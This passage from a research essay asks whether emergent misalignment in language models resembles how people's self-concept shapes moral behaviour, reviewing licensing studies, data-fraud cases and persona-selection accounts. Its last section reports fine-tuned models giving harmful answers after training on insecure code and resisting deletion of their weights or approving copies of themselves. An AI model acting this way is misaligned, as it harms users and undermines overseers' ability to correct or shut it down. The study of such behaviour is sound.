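The pattern can differ in shorter series, where Effron, Bryan and Murnighan found that people cheated most when they believed they had reached their last chance to do so. Their evidence suggested that people wanted to avoid regretting a missed opportunity, not that they were on a slippery slope. An increase in cheating over time is therefore not enough to establish why it happened.

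Even if all these results hold up, they are a poor parallel to emergent misalignment. The people in the jar experiment told bigger lies about jars. The equivalent would be GPT-4o writing increasingly insecure code, with no change in its answers to unrelated questions.

To find that kind of spread in people, researchers would have to follow the jar task with something unrelated, such as a chance to keep a lost wallet, and then compare the liars with people randomly assigned to a version of the task that gave no reason to lie.

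The likely causes of escalation could easily be specific to the task. Someone who no longer feels uneasy about exaggerating the contents of a jar may still feel very uneasy about taking a wallet, and a student who has learned which button pays more has learned nothing that applies to theft. In the jar experiments, the escalation did not reliably extend even to lies told for someone else's benefit.

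### After a good act

Researchers have tested the effects of good acts much more thoroughly than those of bad acts. These experiments help test whether people generally act in line with what they have just learned about themselves. If they do, good acts should lead to more good acts. Other laboratories have repeated many of the experiments, so the results also give some idea of how far to trust the less tested findings on bad acts.

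The strongest evidence for consistency comes from foot-in-the-door studies, including Foss and Dempsey's blood drive study. The average effect in these studies is 0.44, the largest in either meta-analysis. The PET-PEESE test shows no sign of publication bias, and the selection model, which corrects for such bias, raises the estimate slightly, to 0.47.

Still, most of these studies are small, with a median of 74 people, and Ferguson and colleagues know of no large replication. The unpublished results they collected include no foot-in-the-door studies. Many foot-in-the-door studies are decades old, and failed experiments from that time were more easily lost.

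The effect also seems to be narrow. In the other studies, a good first act made no difference on average to later good acts, so something about the foot-in-the-door procedure must matter. Ferguson and colleagues point out that both requests are for help and that the second is always larger than the first. A person who has said yes once may well say yes again without having become more generous in general. If the effect came simply from people concluding that they are good, it should have appeared in the other studies too.

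Licensing, the opposite effect, became a popular topic after Monin and Miller published their experiments on prejudice in 2001. Two meta-analyses, in 2015 and 2017, found average effects of 0.31 and 0.32, but they included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing. This left out foot-in-the-door studies, which also measure what people do after a good act. When Ferguson and colleagues combined all 217 comparisons, the average was 0.04, because licensing and consistency nearly cancelled out.

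Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, rechecked the data behind the earlier figures and found several errors. The worst concerned a study by Mazar and Zhong, in which people who had bought environmentally friendly products then cheated and stole more. The original paper had mislabelled standard errors as standard deviations, so the 2017 meta-analysis entered an effect of about 0.5 twice, once as 3.2 and once as 3.5. After Kuper and Bott corrected the errors and removed overlapping results, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27.

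The two methods of correcting for publication bias then gave different estimates. PET-PEESE reduced the average to −0.05, and the selection model reduced it only to 0.18. In the North American studies, the estimates were further apart, at −0.13 and 0.31.

Kuper and Bott give reasons to think that the selection model's estimate is too high. The model assumed that a study was more likely to be published if its p-value was below 0.05. But licensing researchers had sometimes treated weaker results as support for the theory, so a model with a sharp cut-off at 0.05 misses some of the publication bias. When Kuper and Bott relaxed the cut-off, the estimated effect fell to about 0.05 or lower. They describe this unplanned analysis as exploratory. They conclude that the average effect is very small, though not certainly zero.

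Ferguson and colleagues later reached much the same view with more data. Licensing had looked most reliable in studies that measured whether people's second act was bad, but the team's corrected estimates for those studies were −0.04 and 0.004.

### Repeating the experiments

Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about which results are missing, so large replications are better evidence. In 2016, Many Labs 3, a project that ran the same experiments at many sites, repeated part of Monin and Miller's work with more than 3,000 participants. Ferguson and colleagues report that it found licensing, but with an effect size of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. The average person with a record of rejecting prejudice went on to show more bias than about 81% of the comparison group in the original study, but only about 56% in the replication.

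Other effects did not replicate. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported in 2009 that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. Their groups had only 14 to 17 people each, and the licensing effect sizes were around 0.6. In the three replications by Blanken and colleagues, writing about good qualities did not significantly reduce donations or cooperation. Combining the original and new results gave an average effect size of 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

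In the two laboratory replications, about half of the participants had not written about themselves as instructed, but the evidence for licensing was no stronger among those who had. A separate team repeated Mazar and Zhong's experiments on green products with 1,274 participants and also found no licensing, according to Kuper and Bott.

In a presentation of results titled *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues randomly selected the licensing experiments to replicate, which kept them from choosing the weakest ones. They started with 224 articles connected to earlier reviews of licensing and identified about 110 experiments that could run online. Doctoral students then repeated 22 of them, with the analyses fixed in advance and usually 2.5 times as many participants as the originals.

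Some experiments tested for an effect under two sets of conditions, so the team counted 25 findings. In the original studies, 73% of the findings showed licensing, 4% consistency and 24% neither. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% consistency and 72% neither. That 8% was two findings, one of them only marginally significant.

These results weaken the case for licensing, but less than they seem to, because nearly two thirds of the replications came out in the same direction as the original. A true effect much smaller than the original studies reported could produce that pattern, since the original samples were small and even 2.5 times as many participants may be too few to detect it. Donnelly and colleagues estimate that a typical original study had about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size they later found. Such studies can produce a long list of positive results only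 if researchers or journals discard most of the negative ones.

The five cases of consistency are harder to explain by chance. If none of the 25 effects were real, we would expect fewer than one to reach significance in that direction. Two of the five concerned environmental behaviour and three concerned charitable giving, where a person might reasonably see the second act as a continuation of the first. Some experiments in the audit compared people who recalled a good deed with people who recalled a bad one, so it isn't clear which memory caused the difference.

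Even a successful replication might show that people's choices changed without establishing why. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023) describes the review of a plan to repeat Monin and Miller's second experiment. In that experiment, people who had chosen a Black woman for one imaginary job became more willing to prefer a white man for another. According to the theory of moral credentials, they no longer saw that preference as prejudiced. One reviewer, Ethan Meyers, objected that Monin and Miller had never asked participants how they saw their choices. The replication team agreed to add questions about whether the choices seemed racist or sexist.

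### Whether licensing needs an audience

Defenders of licensing point out that many of the failed replications took place online, where participants are alone and effectively anonymous. If a good deed frees people to behave badly mainly by protecting their reputation, it should have little effect when nobody is watching.

*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, using a prediction registered in advance. The average licensing effect was 0.65 when someone observed the participants and 0.13 when no one did. After a correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and −0.01. When participants were observed, the data were about nine times more likely if licensing exists than if it doesn't, and when they were unobserved, the data favored no licensing by about the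 same ratio.

If this is right, the audit tested licensing under the conditions where it is weakest, because Donnelly and colleagues could use only experiments that worked online, a limitation they acknowledge.

This explanation has two problems. The researchers in these 115 experiments chose whether to include an observer, so the observed and unobserved experiments probably differ in other ways, such as their size, date and tasks. Experiments that deliberately varied the audience have also given conflicting results. Ferguson and colleagues cite one in which licensing occurred only when other people could see both acts, and another in which it occurred only when the second act was private.

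Some of the failures happened in the laboratory rather than online. In their first laboratory replication, Blanken and colleagues told participants that the experimenter would send an email confirming their donation, so although participants sat at separate desks, they had reason to think someone would know what they had pledged.

Ferguson and colleagues also looked at audiences and found no clear effect, but they compared studies in which the same people seemed to be watching both acts with studies in which the audience seemed to change. Neither kind of study is the same as one with no audience, so this result doesn't refute Rotella and colleagues.

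The reply may defend licensing successfully, but it weakens the case that self-concept is the cause. People know about their own good deeds even when nobody is watching, so if a deed licensed them by improving their opinion of themselves, it should also do so in private. But the corrected estimate for unobserved people is almost exactly zero, and Rotella and colleagues call the evidence for motives within the person inconclusive.

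## Whether self-concept carries the effect in people

Most researchers who studied compensation and licensing recorded only what people did, and afterwards used self-concept to explain it. Far fewer measured self-concept or tried to change it. The most striking result from those who did comes from a set of experiments with sunglasses.

### Fake sunglasses and cheating

Gino, Norton and Ariely (2010), in *The Counterfeit Self*, lent students designer sunglasses and told some of them that the glasses were fakes. All the glasses were genuine and cost about $300 a pair. In *Why Wearing Fakes Makes Us Cheat More*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, Ariely says the study was based on the idea that wearing a fake might signal a less honourable self-image, even to the wearer. The researchers expected that people who felt like frauds would be more likely to cheat.

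In the first experiment, 85 female students chose between pictures of authentic and counterfeit products. A computer then showed each student a randomly chosen message saying that, compared with other people, she seemed to prefer one kind or the other. She took a pair of sunglasses from a box labelled either counterfeit or authentic, walked around in them for five minutes, and kept them on for the tests that followed.

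In one test, students had five minutes to work on a sheet of 20 number grids, earning 50 cents for each grid in which they found two numbers that added up to 10. They then dropped the sheet in a recycling box and wrote down their score. The sheets had no names on them, but the researchers had altered two digits on each sheet so that they could later match it to the score the student claimed. The two groups solved about the same number of grids, but 71% of the students who thought they were wearing fakes claimed more than they had solved, compared with 30% of the others.

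The students also did a version of the dot task that Reeck and Ariely later used, in which answering "right" paid more. When the left side clearly had more dots, students in "fake" glasses still answered "right" about 11.5 times out of 17, compared with about 9.6 times for the others.

These effects are very large. The gap between 71% and 30% corresponds to a Hedges' g of about 1, whereas the average effect of a bad act in the meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues was 0.23, towards better behaviour.

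In the second experiment, 91 students could see that they got their glasses by chance, based on a letter in their ID number. This time 69% of the "fake" group cheated on the grids, compared with 26% of the others.

That result is hard to explain with the theory that people infer their character from their conduct. A student who picks up fakes because her ID has an F on it learns nothing about her own taste for fakes, much as the bookkeeper learned almost nothing about herself from padding a claim under threat. The effect should therefore have been far smaller when students had no choice, but it was about the same size. Gino and colleagues conclude that choice probably doesn't drive the result, though they note that the students still agreed to put the glasses on. The students may instead have inferred that experimenters who hand out counterfeit goods were unlikely to mind a little cheating.

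In the third experiment, 79 students wearing the glasses rated how likely the people they knew were to do dishonest things such as inflating an expense report. On a nine-point scale, the "fake" group averaged 5.3 and the others 4.3. The "fake" group also put less trust in everyday excuses about traffic and lost emails, and expected more dishonesty from two fictional managers.

This makes the study the closest human counterpart to emergent misalignment. A narrow fact about the students' eyewear apparently changed both their conduct on an unrelated task and their general outlook. But their darker view of other people also fits the less interesting explanation that the session made dishonesty seem common and accepted. The students could have formed that impression without changing their view of themselves.

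### What the measure of self-alienation can establish

In their last experiment, Gino and colleagues tested whether the "fake" label increased cheating or the "authentic" label reduced it. They gave 100 students the same glasses, telling some that the glasses were fake, some that they were authentic, and a third nothing about where they came from. In the "fake" group 74% cheated, compared with 42% of those told nothing and 30% of the "authentic" group. The last two figures were not reliably different, so the "fake" label seems to have increased cheating.

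The students also rated four statements about self-alienation, such as "Right now, I feel out of touch with the 'real me'". On a scale from 1 to 7, the "fake" group averaged 4.5 and the other two groups about 3.7. When the researchers controlled for these ratings, the standardised effect of the fake label on claimed scores fell from 0.29 to 0.12. Because self-alienation statistically accounted for nearly 60% of the effect, the researchers concluded that feeling inauthentic drives dishonesty.

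The numbers can't support that conclusion, because the researchers randomly assigned the glasses but not the feelings. Suppose that some students simply stop taking the session seriously, and that the fake label has this effect on more of them: 60 out of 100, compared with 20 out of 100 who get the authentic label. Of the students who have stopped taking it seriously, 90% cheat, and 90% say they feel alienated, perhaps because they answer the questionnaire flippantly. Of the students who still take it seriously, 20% cheat and 20% say they feel alienated. Feeling alienated has no effect on anyone's cheating. The results would look like this:

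| Students | Cheating with "fake" glasses | Cheating with "authentic" glasses | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 62% | 34% | 28 points |
| Those who say they feel alienated | 81% | 57% | 24 points |
| Those who don't | 31% | 22% | 9 points |

Averaged over students who do and don't feel alienated, the difference shrinks from 28 points to about 16. In a standard mediation analysis, self-alienation would therefore appear to explain over 40% of the effect, even though by construction it explains none of it.

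For the same reason, the result doesn't rule out priming, the idea that the word "fake" simply brought dishonesty to mind, although Gino and colleagues argue that it does. The word could have made students feel less genuine and, separately, more inclined to cheat.

Another problem is that the paper does not state whether the students filled in the questionnaire before or after they had the chance to cheat. If they filled it in afterwards, some of them may have felt out of touch with themselves because they had just cheated.

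Even if self-alienation did cause the cheating, it would differ from the change in the self-concept account, where the bookkeeper concludes that she is someone who cuts corners. A person who feels out of touch with the "real me" hasn't concluded that her real self is dishonest. She may well still think of herself as honest, which would explain why her present behaviour feels alien to her.

### How far to trust the sunglasses data

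No other laboratory appears to have published a direct replication. A later paper, *Counterfeit Luxury Consumption in a Social Context*, reports that women who inferred from other people's reactions that their fake had been spotted became more anxious, and that more anxious women were less willing to excuse buying counterfeits. The experiment and its outcome were different, but the result does not support the idea that fakes make people laxer in general.

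The sunglasses paper, *The Counterfeit Self*, does not seem to have been corrected or retracted either. Its page on the Association for Psychological Science's site shows only the abstract. The origin of the data still matters because of what has happened to other papers by two of the three authors. Norton and Ariely have both reported on this paper on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors say who handled the data. The entry lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, but the site does not check the answers it posts.

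In 2023 Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, the behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada, presented evidence of fraud in four of Gino's papers. Journals have retracted all four, and Harvard fired her after an investigation found evidence of data tampering. The bloggers said that, to the best of their knowledge, none of her co-authors had helped collect the data in question.

Two of the four papers were on closely related topics. *The Moral Virtue of Authenticity* (2015), by Gino, Maryam Kouchaki and Adam Galinsky, reported that people feel immoral after behaving inauthentically. Its page on Many Co-Authors records the retraction. *Evil Genius?* (2014), by Gino and Scott Wiltermuth, reported that people who had cheated on one task were more creative on later, unrelated tasks, which would also have been evidence that one dishonest act can have broad effects on a person.

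Gino denies the accusations. In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, on her website Francesca v. Harvard, she argues that the bloggers and Harvard misread the data. In October 2023 she also claimed to have found an Excel file proving that Harvard had used the wrong dataset for another study. Harvard replied that she had fabricated the file and put it on her laptop, and she later took the claim down. In July, Simonsohn (2026) reported in *Metadata Falsificada* that her lawsuit against Harvard was continuing, with a trial scheduled for December 2026. A court has dismissed her case against the bloggers.

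Data Colada published a fifth post about Gino's work on 10 November 2026. *Data Falsificada #5* examines Study 2 of a 2011 paper by Adam Grant, Gino and David Hofmann, not the sunglasses paper. In that study, teams with outgoing or reserved leaders had ten minutes to fold as many T-shirts as they could. The bloggers compared the published data with an earlier file from a research assistant and found different T-shirt counts for 29 of the 159 people who appeared in both. They present the changes as evidence of fraud. The experiment took place in 2010 at the University of North Carolina, where Gino was working when she wrote the sunglasses paper.

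Journals have also retracted two of Ariely's papers. Gino co-wrote the first, a 2012 paper claiming that people are more honest when they sign a pledge at the top of a form than at the bottom. Data Colada concluded that two different people had independently faked data for two of its three studies. Ariely supplied the data from a car insurer for one of those studies and has denied faking the data.

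The second retraction, in September 2026, was of a 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, had examined data files that another researcher received by email in 2006, after a replication of the study failed. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), they believed someone had severely tampered with the data or made them up. Ariely's co-author, Klaus Wertenbroch, found the evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely agreed that the data "cannot be trusted" and said he was not sure how it had happened.

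None of these findings is about the sunglasses data, and nobody appears to have published evidence that anyone altered them. But the experiment has not been replicated, so readers have to trust its raw data, which is hard to do here. It is safest to treat the 71% and 30% figures as unconfirmed and not to rely on them for either link of the chain.

### Whether people see themselves differently after doing wrong

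*Straying From the Righteous Path and From Ourselves* (Christy, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) offers some independent evidence on the first link, since neither Gino nor Ariely was on the team. The researchers used the same four self-alienation questions, along with some others, to measure how well people feel they know themselves.

In the first study, 183 students kept a diary for five days, rating how well words such as "honest" and "selfish" described their behaviour over the past 24 hours and how well they felt they knew themselves. On days when students rated their behaviour as less moral than usual, they also felt they knew themselves less well. This relation weakened but remained when the researchers controlled for self-esteem. Because the researchers did not assign the good and bad days, tiredness or unhappiness alone may have made students behave worse and feel less sure of themselves.

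The next study was an online experiment with 488 people. Some read a list of 20 misdeeds, such as lying to a parent or physically hurting someone, and ticked those they had committed. Others did the same with good deeds, and a neutral group ticked ordinary things people do when they buy groceries. The misdeeds group felt they knew themselves less well than the good-deeds group did, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the difference between the misdeeds group and the neutral group was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and could easily be chance.

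The comparison with the grocery group suggests that thinking about good deeds slightly strengthened people's sense of who they are. Without that group, the researchers could have taken the result as evidence that misdeeds disturb that sense. Christy and colleagues report clearer effects of immoral behaviour across their experiments as a whole, including one in which they gave people false feedback about how moral their decisions had been.

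The checklist was also a weak test. People ticked about 11 of the 20 misdeeds on average, but they presumably already knew they had done these things, so they gained no new evidence about their character. By Bayes' rule, a reminder of old evidence should change a belief only if the person had forgotten that evidence.

Christy and colleagues explain their findings with earlier research suggesting that people assume the "true self" is good. If so, someone who behaves badly will tend to feel that she was not being herself. She could then still believe she is honest, which is nearly the opposite of what the first link requires. Wrongdoing may even improve how people see themselves in some respects. A 2019 paper by Wakeman, Moore and Gino is titled *A Counterfeit Competence: After Threat, Cheating Boosts One's Self-image*. Many Co-Authors lists Gino as having collected none of the paper's data.

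People can feel different about themselves after doing wrong, or after thinking about it, but there is little experimental evidence that a single act makes them conclude that they are bad.

### Whether self-concept affects cheating

The second link is easier to test alone, because an experimenter can try to remind people of their moral standards or identity without first getting them to do wrong. The best-known attempt is the moral-reminder experiment in the 2008 paper by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, whose theory implies that people cheat less when they have their moral standards in mind.

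The researchers asked 229 students to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school, and then gave them the number grids. Students who could cheat claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 grids after listing books but only 2.77 after listing commandments, a difference of 1.45 grids, or a Cohen's d (much the same measure as Hedges' g) of 0.48. Students who had to hand in their worksheets solved an average of about 3.1 after either list, so the moral reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

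Ten years later, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 2018). They fixed the procedure in advance, and the original researchers supplied materials and approved the plan. As in the original, half the grids had no solution, students worked in large groups, and two students drawn at random were to receive $10 for each grid they claimed to have solved.

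The main analysis covered 4,674 people from 19 of the laboratories. Students who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after listing commandments than after listing books, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. The reminder made no detectable difference, and the interval excludes any reduction larger than 0.09 grids, about a sixteenth of the original effect.

Amir, Mazar and Ariely welcomed the replication but suggested that its result might have differed because the groups in each session were smaller and students might now know more about research on dishonesty (Medical Xpress, 2018). The replication team noted that the original study took place at an elite university and that its result might have been due to chance. Retraction Watch reports that in 2024 the *Journal of Marketing Research* attached an expression of concern to a 2008 paper of Ariely's on dishonesty because of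 doubts about whether its results can be replicated. The description matches the original study.

The failed replication is evidence that moral reminders don't reduce cheating, but it is only indirect evidence against the theory. Neither team measured how honest the students thought they were. Listing commandments may not affect how people think about their own honesty, in which case the experiment never tested whether self-concept keeps people from cheating.

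Christopher Bryan, Gabrielle Adams and Benoît Monin tried a more direct method in *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater* (2013). In one experiment, people flipped a coin ten times at home and reported the results online, earning a dollar for each head. Those told "Please don't cheat" reported more heads than chance would explain, while those told "Please don't be a cheater" showed no sign of having cheated. The researchers argue that the word "cheater" makes cheating a matter of identity rather than a single act, and people don't want to see themselves as cheaters.

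Other laboratories have had mixed results with the cheating experiment. The larger tests concern a related experiment on voting. In 2011 Bryan and colleagues reported that more people voted after a survey about being "a voter" than after one about "voting". Alan Gerber and colleagues then tried similar wording on several thousand Americans before primary elections in 2014 and found no effect on turnout. Bryan, David Yeager and Joseph O'Brien replied in 2019 that those elections were too dull for the wording to matter and that the null result depended on questionable choices in the analysis. The effect may exist in some circumstances, but it is too uncertain to rely on.

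If the effect does exist, it supports a different idea from the second link. The people who read "cheater" had not yet cheated and presumably thought of themselves as honest. The wording made cheating a greater threat to that self-concept, so they behaved better. That threat is the deterrent in Bodner and Prelec's model. Neither experiment shows how someone behaves once she believes she is a cheater, which is what matters for the bookkeeper and for emergent misalignment.

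Research on moral identity measures the self-concept people already have. Moral identity is how important being moral is to someone's sense of who they are, and psychologists usually measure it by asking people how much being fair, caring or honest matters to them. Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer pooled 111 studies in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?* (2016) and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral conduct, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.25. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in conduct associated with moral identity, about 5%.

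Even that correlation probably overstates the effect of moral identity on behavior. It was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, where people who like to look good can exaggerate both their principles and their deeds. It was lowest in studies that measured moral identity indirectly or tried to bring it to mind experimentally. Upbringing or temperament could also lead a person both to value honesty and to act honestly.

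The scale also doesn't measure whether a person believes she is dishonest, which is what the self-concept account is about. It measures moral identity, or how much being dishonest would bother her. A person can care a lot about honesty and believe that she falls short of it, or not care and believe that she is honest enough. In the theory of moral credits, someone who cares more would be quicker to make amends.

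### Young offenders and the delinquent label

These experiments last minutes, or days at most, and a person's self-concept may take much longer to change. Criminologists have studied a slower version of the chain for decades, called labelling theory. For example, a boy steals a bicycle, the police arrest him, and his teachers and neighbours begin to treat him as a delinquent. He comes to see himself as one and then offends more.

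The best evidence that official treatment can make offending worse comes from trials that assigned it at random or nearly so. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 of these trials, covering 7,304 young people, in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (2010). The authorities took some of the young people through the juvenile justice system and either released the others or sent them to a programme outside it. Those who went through the system offended slightly more afterwards, on average.

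Both groups in the trials had already got into trouble, so the first offence can't explain the difference between them. The trials varied the court's response, which makes them good evidence about the effect of labels. They are poor evidence on whether a boy infers what kind of person he is from his own theft, as the self-concept account claims. Most of the trials also didn't measure self-concept, and the difference may have other causes. A teenager who goes to court can lose his place at school or meet more experienced offenders, and some of the young people outside the system got help that the others did not.

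Long-running surveys do measure identity. Ross Matsueda's *Reflected Appraisals, Parental Labeling, and Delinquency* (1992) used repeated interviews with the same teenagers from a national American survey. Those who thought others saw them as rule-breakers later reported more delinquency. This belief statistically accounted for much of the link between their parents' actual opinion of them and their later delinquency.

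Emily Restivo and Mark Lanier came closer to testing the whole chain in *Measuring the Contextual Effects and Mitigating Factors of Labeling Theory* (2015). They compared teenagers who had been through official intervention with matched teenagers who had not. The first group later developed a stronger delinquent identity, which was associated with more offending.

This is the human evidence that best fits both links in the direction of moral consistency. It covers real offences, a self-concept that includes being delinquent, and effects that last well beyond a laboratory session. Its weakness, as in the sunglasses analysis, is that nobody randomly assigned the identity. The labelled teenagers in Restivo and Lanier's study also expected less of their futures and spent more time with delinquent friends, and both of these were also associated with more offending. Matching the teenagers on their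 earlier lives makes it more likely that the intervention caused these changes, but it can't show whether teenagers reoffended because they thought of themselves as delinquent or because they spent more time with delinquent friends.

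## What the hypothesis says when applied to a language model

To test the self-concept hypothesis on a language model, researchers need a definition of self-concept that doesn't depend on what the model says about itself or on whether it is conscious. They can ask a teenager whether he thinks of himself as delinquent, but a model's answer to the same question may be unrelated to how it answers anything else.

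### A definition by function

A language model has a self-concept, in the sense needed here, if it contains information that meets three conditions:

1. The information is about the assistant. It represents what the "I" in the assistant's answers is like, such as careful or malicious.
2. It is separable from the model's knowledge of other characters. It could change while the model went on portraying Gandhi or a pirate exactly as before.
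3. The model uses it in choosing outputs. Altering it would alter answers to ordinary requests, as well as answers to questions about the assistant.

None of this requires experience. A chess program would meet similar conditions if it stored an estimate of its own strength and used it to decide whether to accept a draw.

The hypothesis is then that narrow fine-tuning changes this information, and that the change causes at least part of the bad behaviour on unrelated questions. It would be false for a model that became broadly misaligned while the information stayed the same, or that still misbehaved as often after researchers restored the information to its earlier state.

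The best evidence that models can learn and use such information comes from *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), which fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short exchanges about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it is its weights and ends when no copy of them exists. Other versions learned that they are the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Hao and Ho filtered out any statement of a preference, intention or value. They then described to the models a maintainer who planned to end one of these things and keep the rest.

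Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. The increase was 52 points for models that had learned to identify with the running process. The models usually became more likely to accept losing things they had not learned to identify with, so the training did not make them resist loss in general. This shows that a model can learn a description of itself and apply it in situations that the description never mentions. But these descriptions had nothing to do with moral character, and every choice was hypothetical.

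The experiment is weaker evidence that the information is separable. When Hao and Ho proposed making a needless copy of a system, the models that identified with their weights approved copying themselves 53% of the time, up from 15%, and copying an unrelated system 29% of the time, up from zero. For all five identities, approval of copying the unrelated system rose by more than half as much as approval of copying the model itself.

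*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a more direct doubt about separability. The researchers trained a model to write 8,000 stories about people. In half of them, a helpful character starts talking about bees when someone says not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character talks about crows instead. In ordinary chats afterwards, the assistant took up the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%, and swapping the bees and crows did not change the pattern. When instructed to be dismissive, the model mostly took up the dismissive character's habit.

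The training had apparently changed how the model predicts helpful people will behave, and the assistant changed because the model represents it as a helpful person. The model may therefore have learned little that is specific to the assistant, perhaps not much more than which people it resembles. Those resemblances can include some that no developer chose. In another experiment, the assistant adopted habits from characters with mugs or diplomas from elite universities 50% of the time, compared with 22% for characters with mugs or diplomas from less prestigious universities.

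Some evidence suggests that the assistant has a special place among the characters a language model can play. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had a Llama model play characters such as a pirate and a dragon and asked each whether it had written a given text. For the most distinctive characters, the answer correlated well with how much more predictable the text was to that character than to the assistant. The correlation was rarely as good when another character replaced the assistant as the baseline. This is a correlation in one model, and it concerns style more than morals.

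A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) bears on whether models use such information. Partway through a conversation, the researchers edited the stored internal activity that tracked the model's current persona, without changing any of the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. The stored persona information lasted only as long as the conversation, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights.

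### Three versions of the hypothesis

Consider the GPT-4o model that learned to write insecure code and then proposed Nazis as dinner guests. People who say that its self-concept changed could mean any of these:

- Self-description: training teaches the model something like "I harm people who trust me", and the model acts on that description when it chooses dinner guests.
- Character inference: training makes the model more likely to write as the sort of character who would give a novice insecure code, and that character also chooses bad dinner guests.
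- By-product: training makes the model behave badly by some other route. It may also learn to describe itself as bad, but correcting the description would not improve its behaviour.

The self-description version is closest to the human case, in which the bookkeeper comes to see herself as someone who cuts corners. The by-product version contradicts the hypothesis, though it can predict much of the same evidence. If a misaligned model rates its own alignment at 40 out of 100, that rating is consistent with all three versions.

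A novelist writing a villain can illustrate the difference between self-description and character inference. If she decides in chapter two that he poisoned a neighbour, she will probably make him crueller in chapter ten. She decides separately what he thinks of himself. He may know that he is wicked, or he may believe he is a decent man among fools. His conduct changes because of the novelist's idea of him in character inference, but because of his own idea of himself in self-description.

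Some models give harmful answers even though they describe themselves as well-behaved. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad examples. After training on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice, the model always chose the description of a well-behaved AI as more like itself. Yet it gave a harmful answer at least once in ten tries to between 65% and 97% of the test questions. This counts against self-description as an explanation for those models' behavior, unless the information they act on differs from the descriptions they choose.

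Character inference only partly meets the definition of a self-concept. The network's estimate of what the assistant is like is about the assistant, and it affects the outputs. It is unclear how far this estimate can be separated from the network's knowledge of other characters, which is the question the bees and crows raise.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the leading account of character inference. They work at Anthropic, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers. Their account, which capitalizes the Assistant to mark it as a character, has four parts:

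1. Pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. The network learns a probability distribution over them, which contains various hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Later training updates the distribution, and each training example serves as evidence. If an example pairs input x with answer y, hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer y gain weight, and hypotheses that predict the opposite lose it.
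3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the conversation so far affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the AI system behaves. To predict its behaviour, one should ask, "What would the Assistant do?"

The hypothesis explains emergent misalignment by the sort of character that would slip security holes into someone's code. That character might be malicious, intent on sabotaging users, or just sarcastic. Training on such code gives all of these characters more weight, and any of them might also recommend Nazis as dinner guests. The third part of the hypothesis explains why the same model can suggest Gandhi on the next run.

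Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona, that the network always stays in character, or that it simulates the character well. They leave open whether the Assistant explains everything an AI system does. The network could be like a neutral operating system that the Assistant runs on, or it could have alien goals of its own and wear the Assistant as a mask. These reservations are reasonable, but they make the account hard to refute, because Marks and colleagues can attribute an odd answer to either an unusual persona or a poor performance of the usual one.

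On a stricter view, which they call "fine-tuning = conditioning", the fine-tuned network still only predicts text, but with revised probabilities for who is writing it. They think this is somewhat too strong. In one test, a user wrote that they would flip a coin and give the model a pleasant task if it came up heads, or ask for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such messages, the network before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected the text of the user's turn.

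The strict view also seems to predict more misalignment than was observed. Suppose the network starts with odds of one in a million that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious Assistant is four times as likely as a good one to write each insecure answer. Ten independent examples would multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and make malice as likely as not. After 6,000 examples, malice would be practically certain. Yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only about 6% of the questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. Perhaps a malicious character answers most harmless questions politely, or perhaps much of the probability goes to a character who is malicious only about code. Persona selection allows for both explanations but does not predict how much either matters.

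Other results suggest that the account is incomplete. *Story Imprinting* points out that third-person stories about people are not direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, and that no familiar persona talks about bees when someone says "don't". Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages the network's ability to tell personas apart. They had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters. Training on insecure code raised the share of answers at either end of the scale from 19% to 73%, as if the characters' views had become less nuanced. But training on secure code raised the share to 48%, so more than half of the rise may have little to do with harm.

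### Why the arithmetic cannot choose between them

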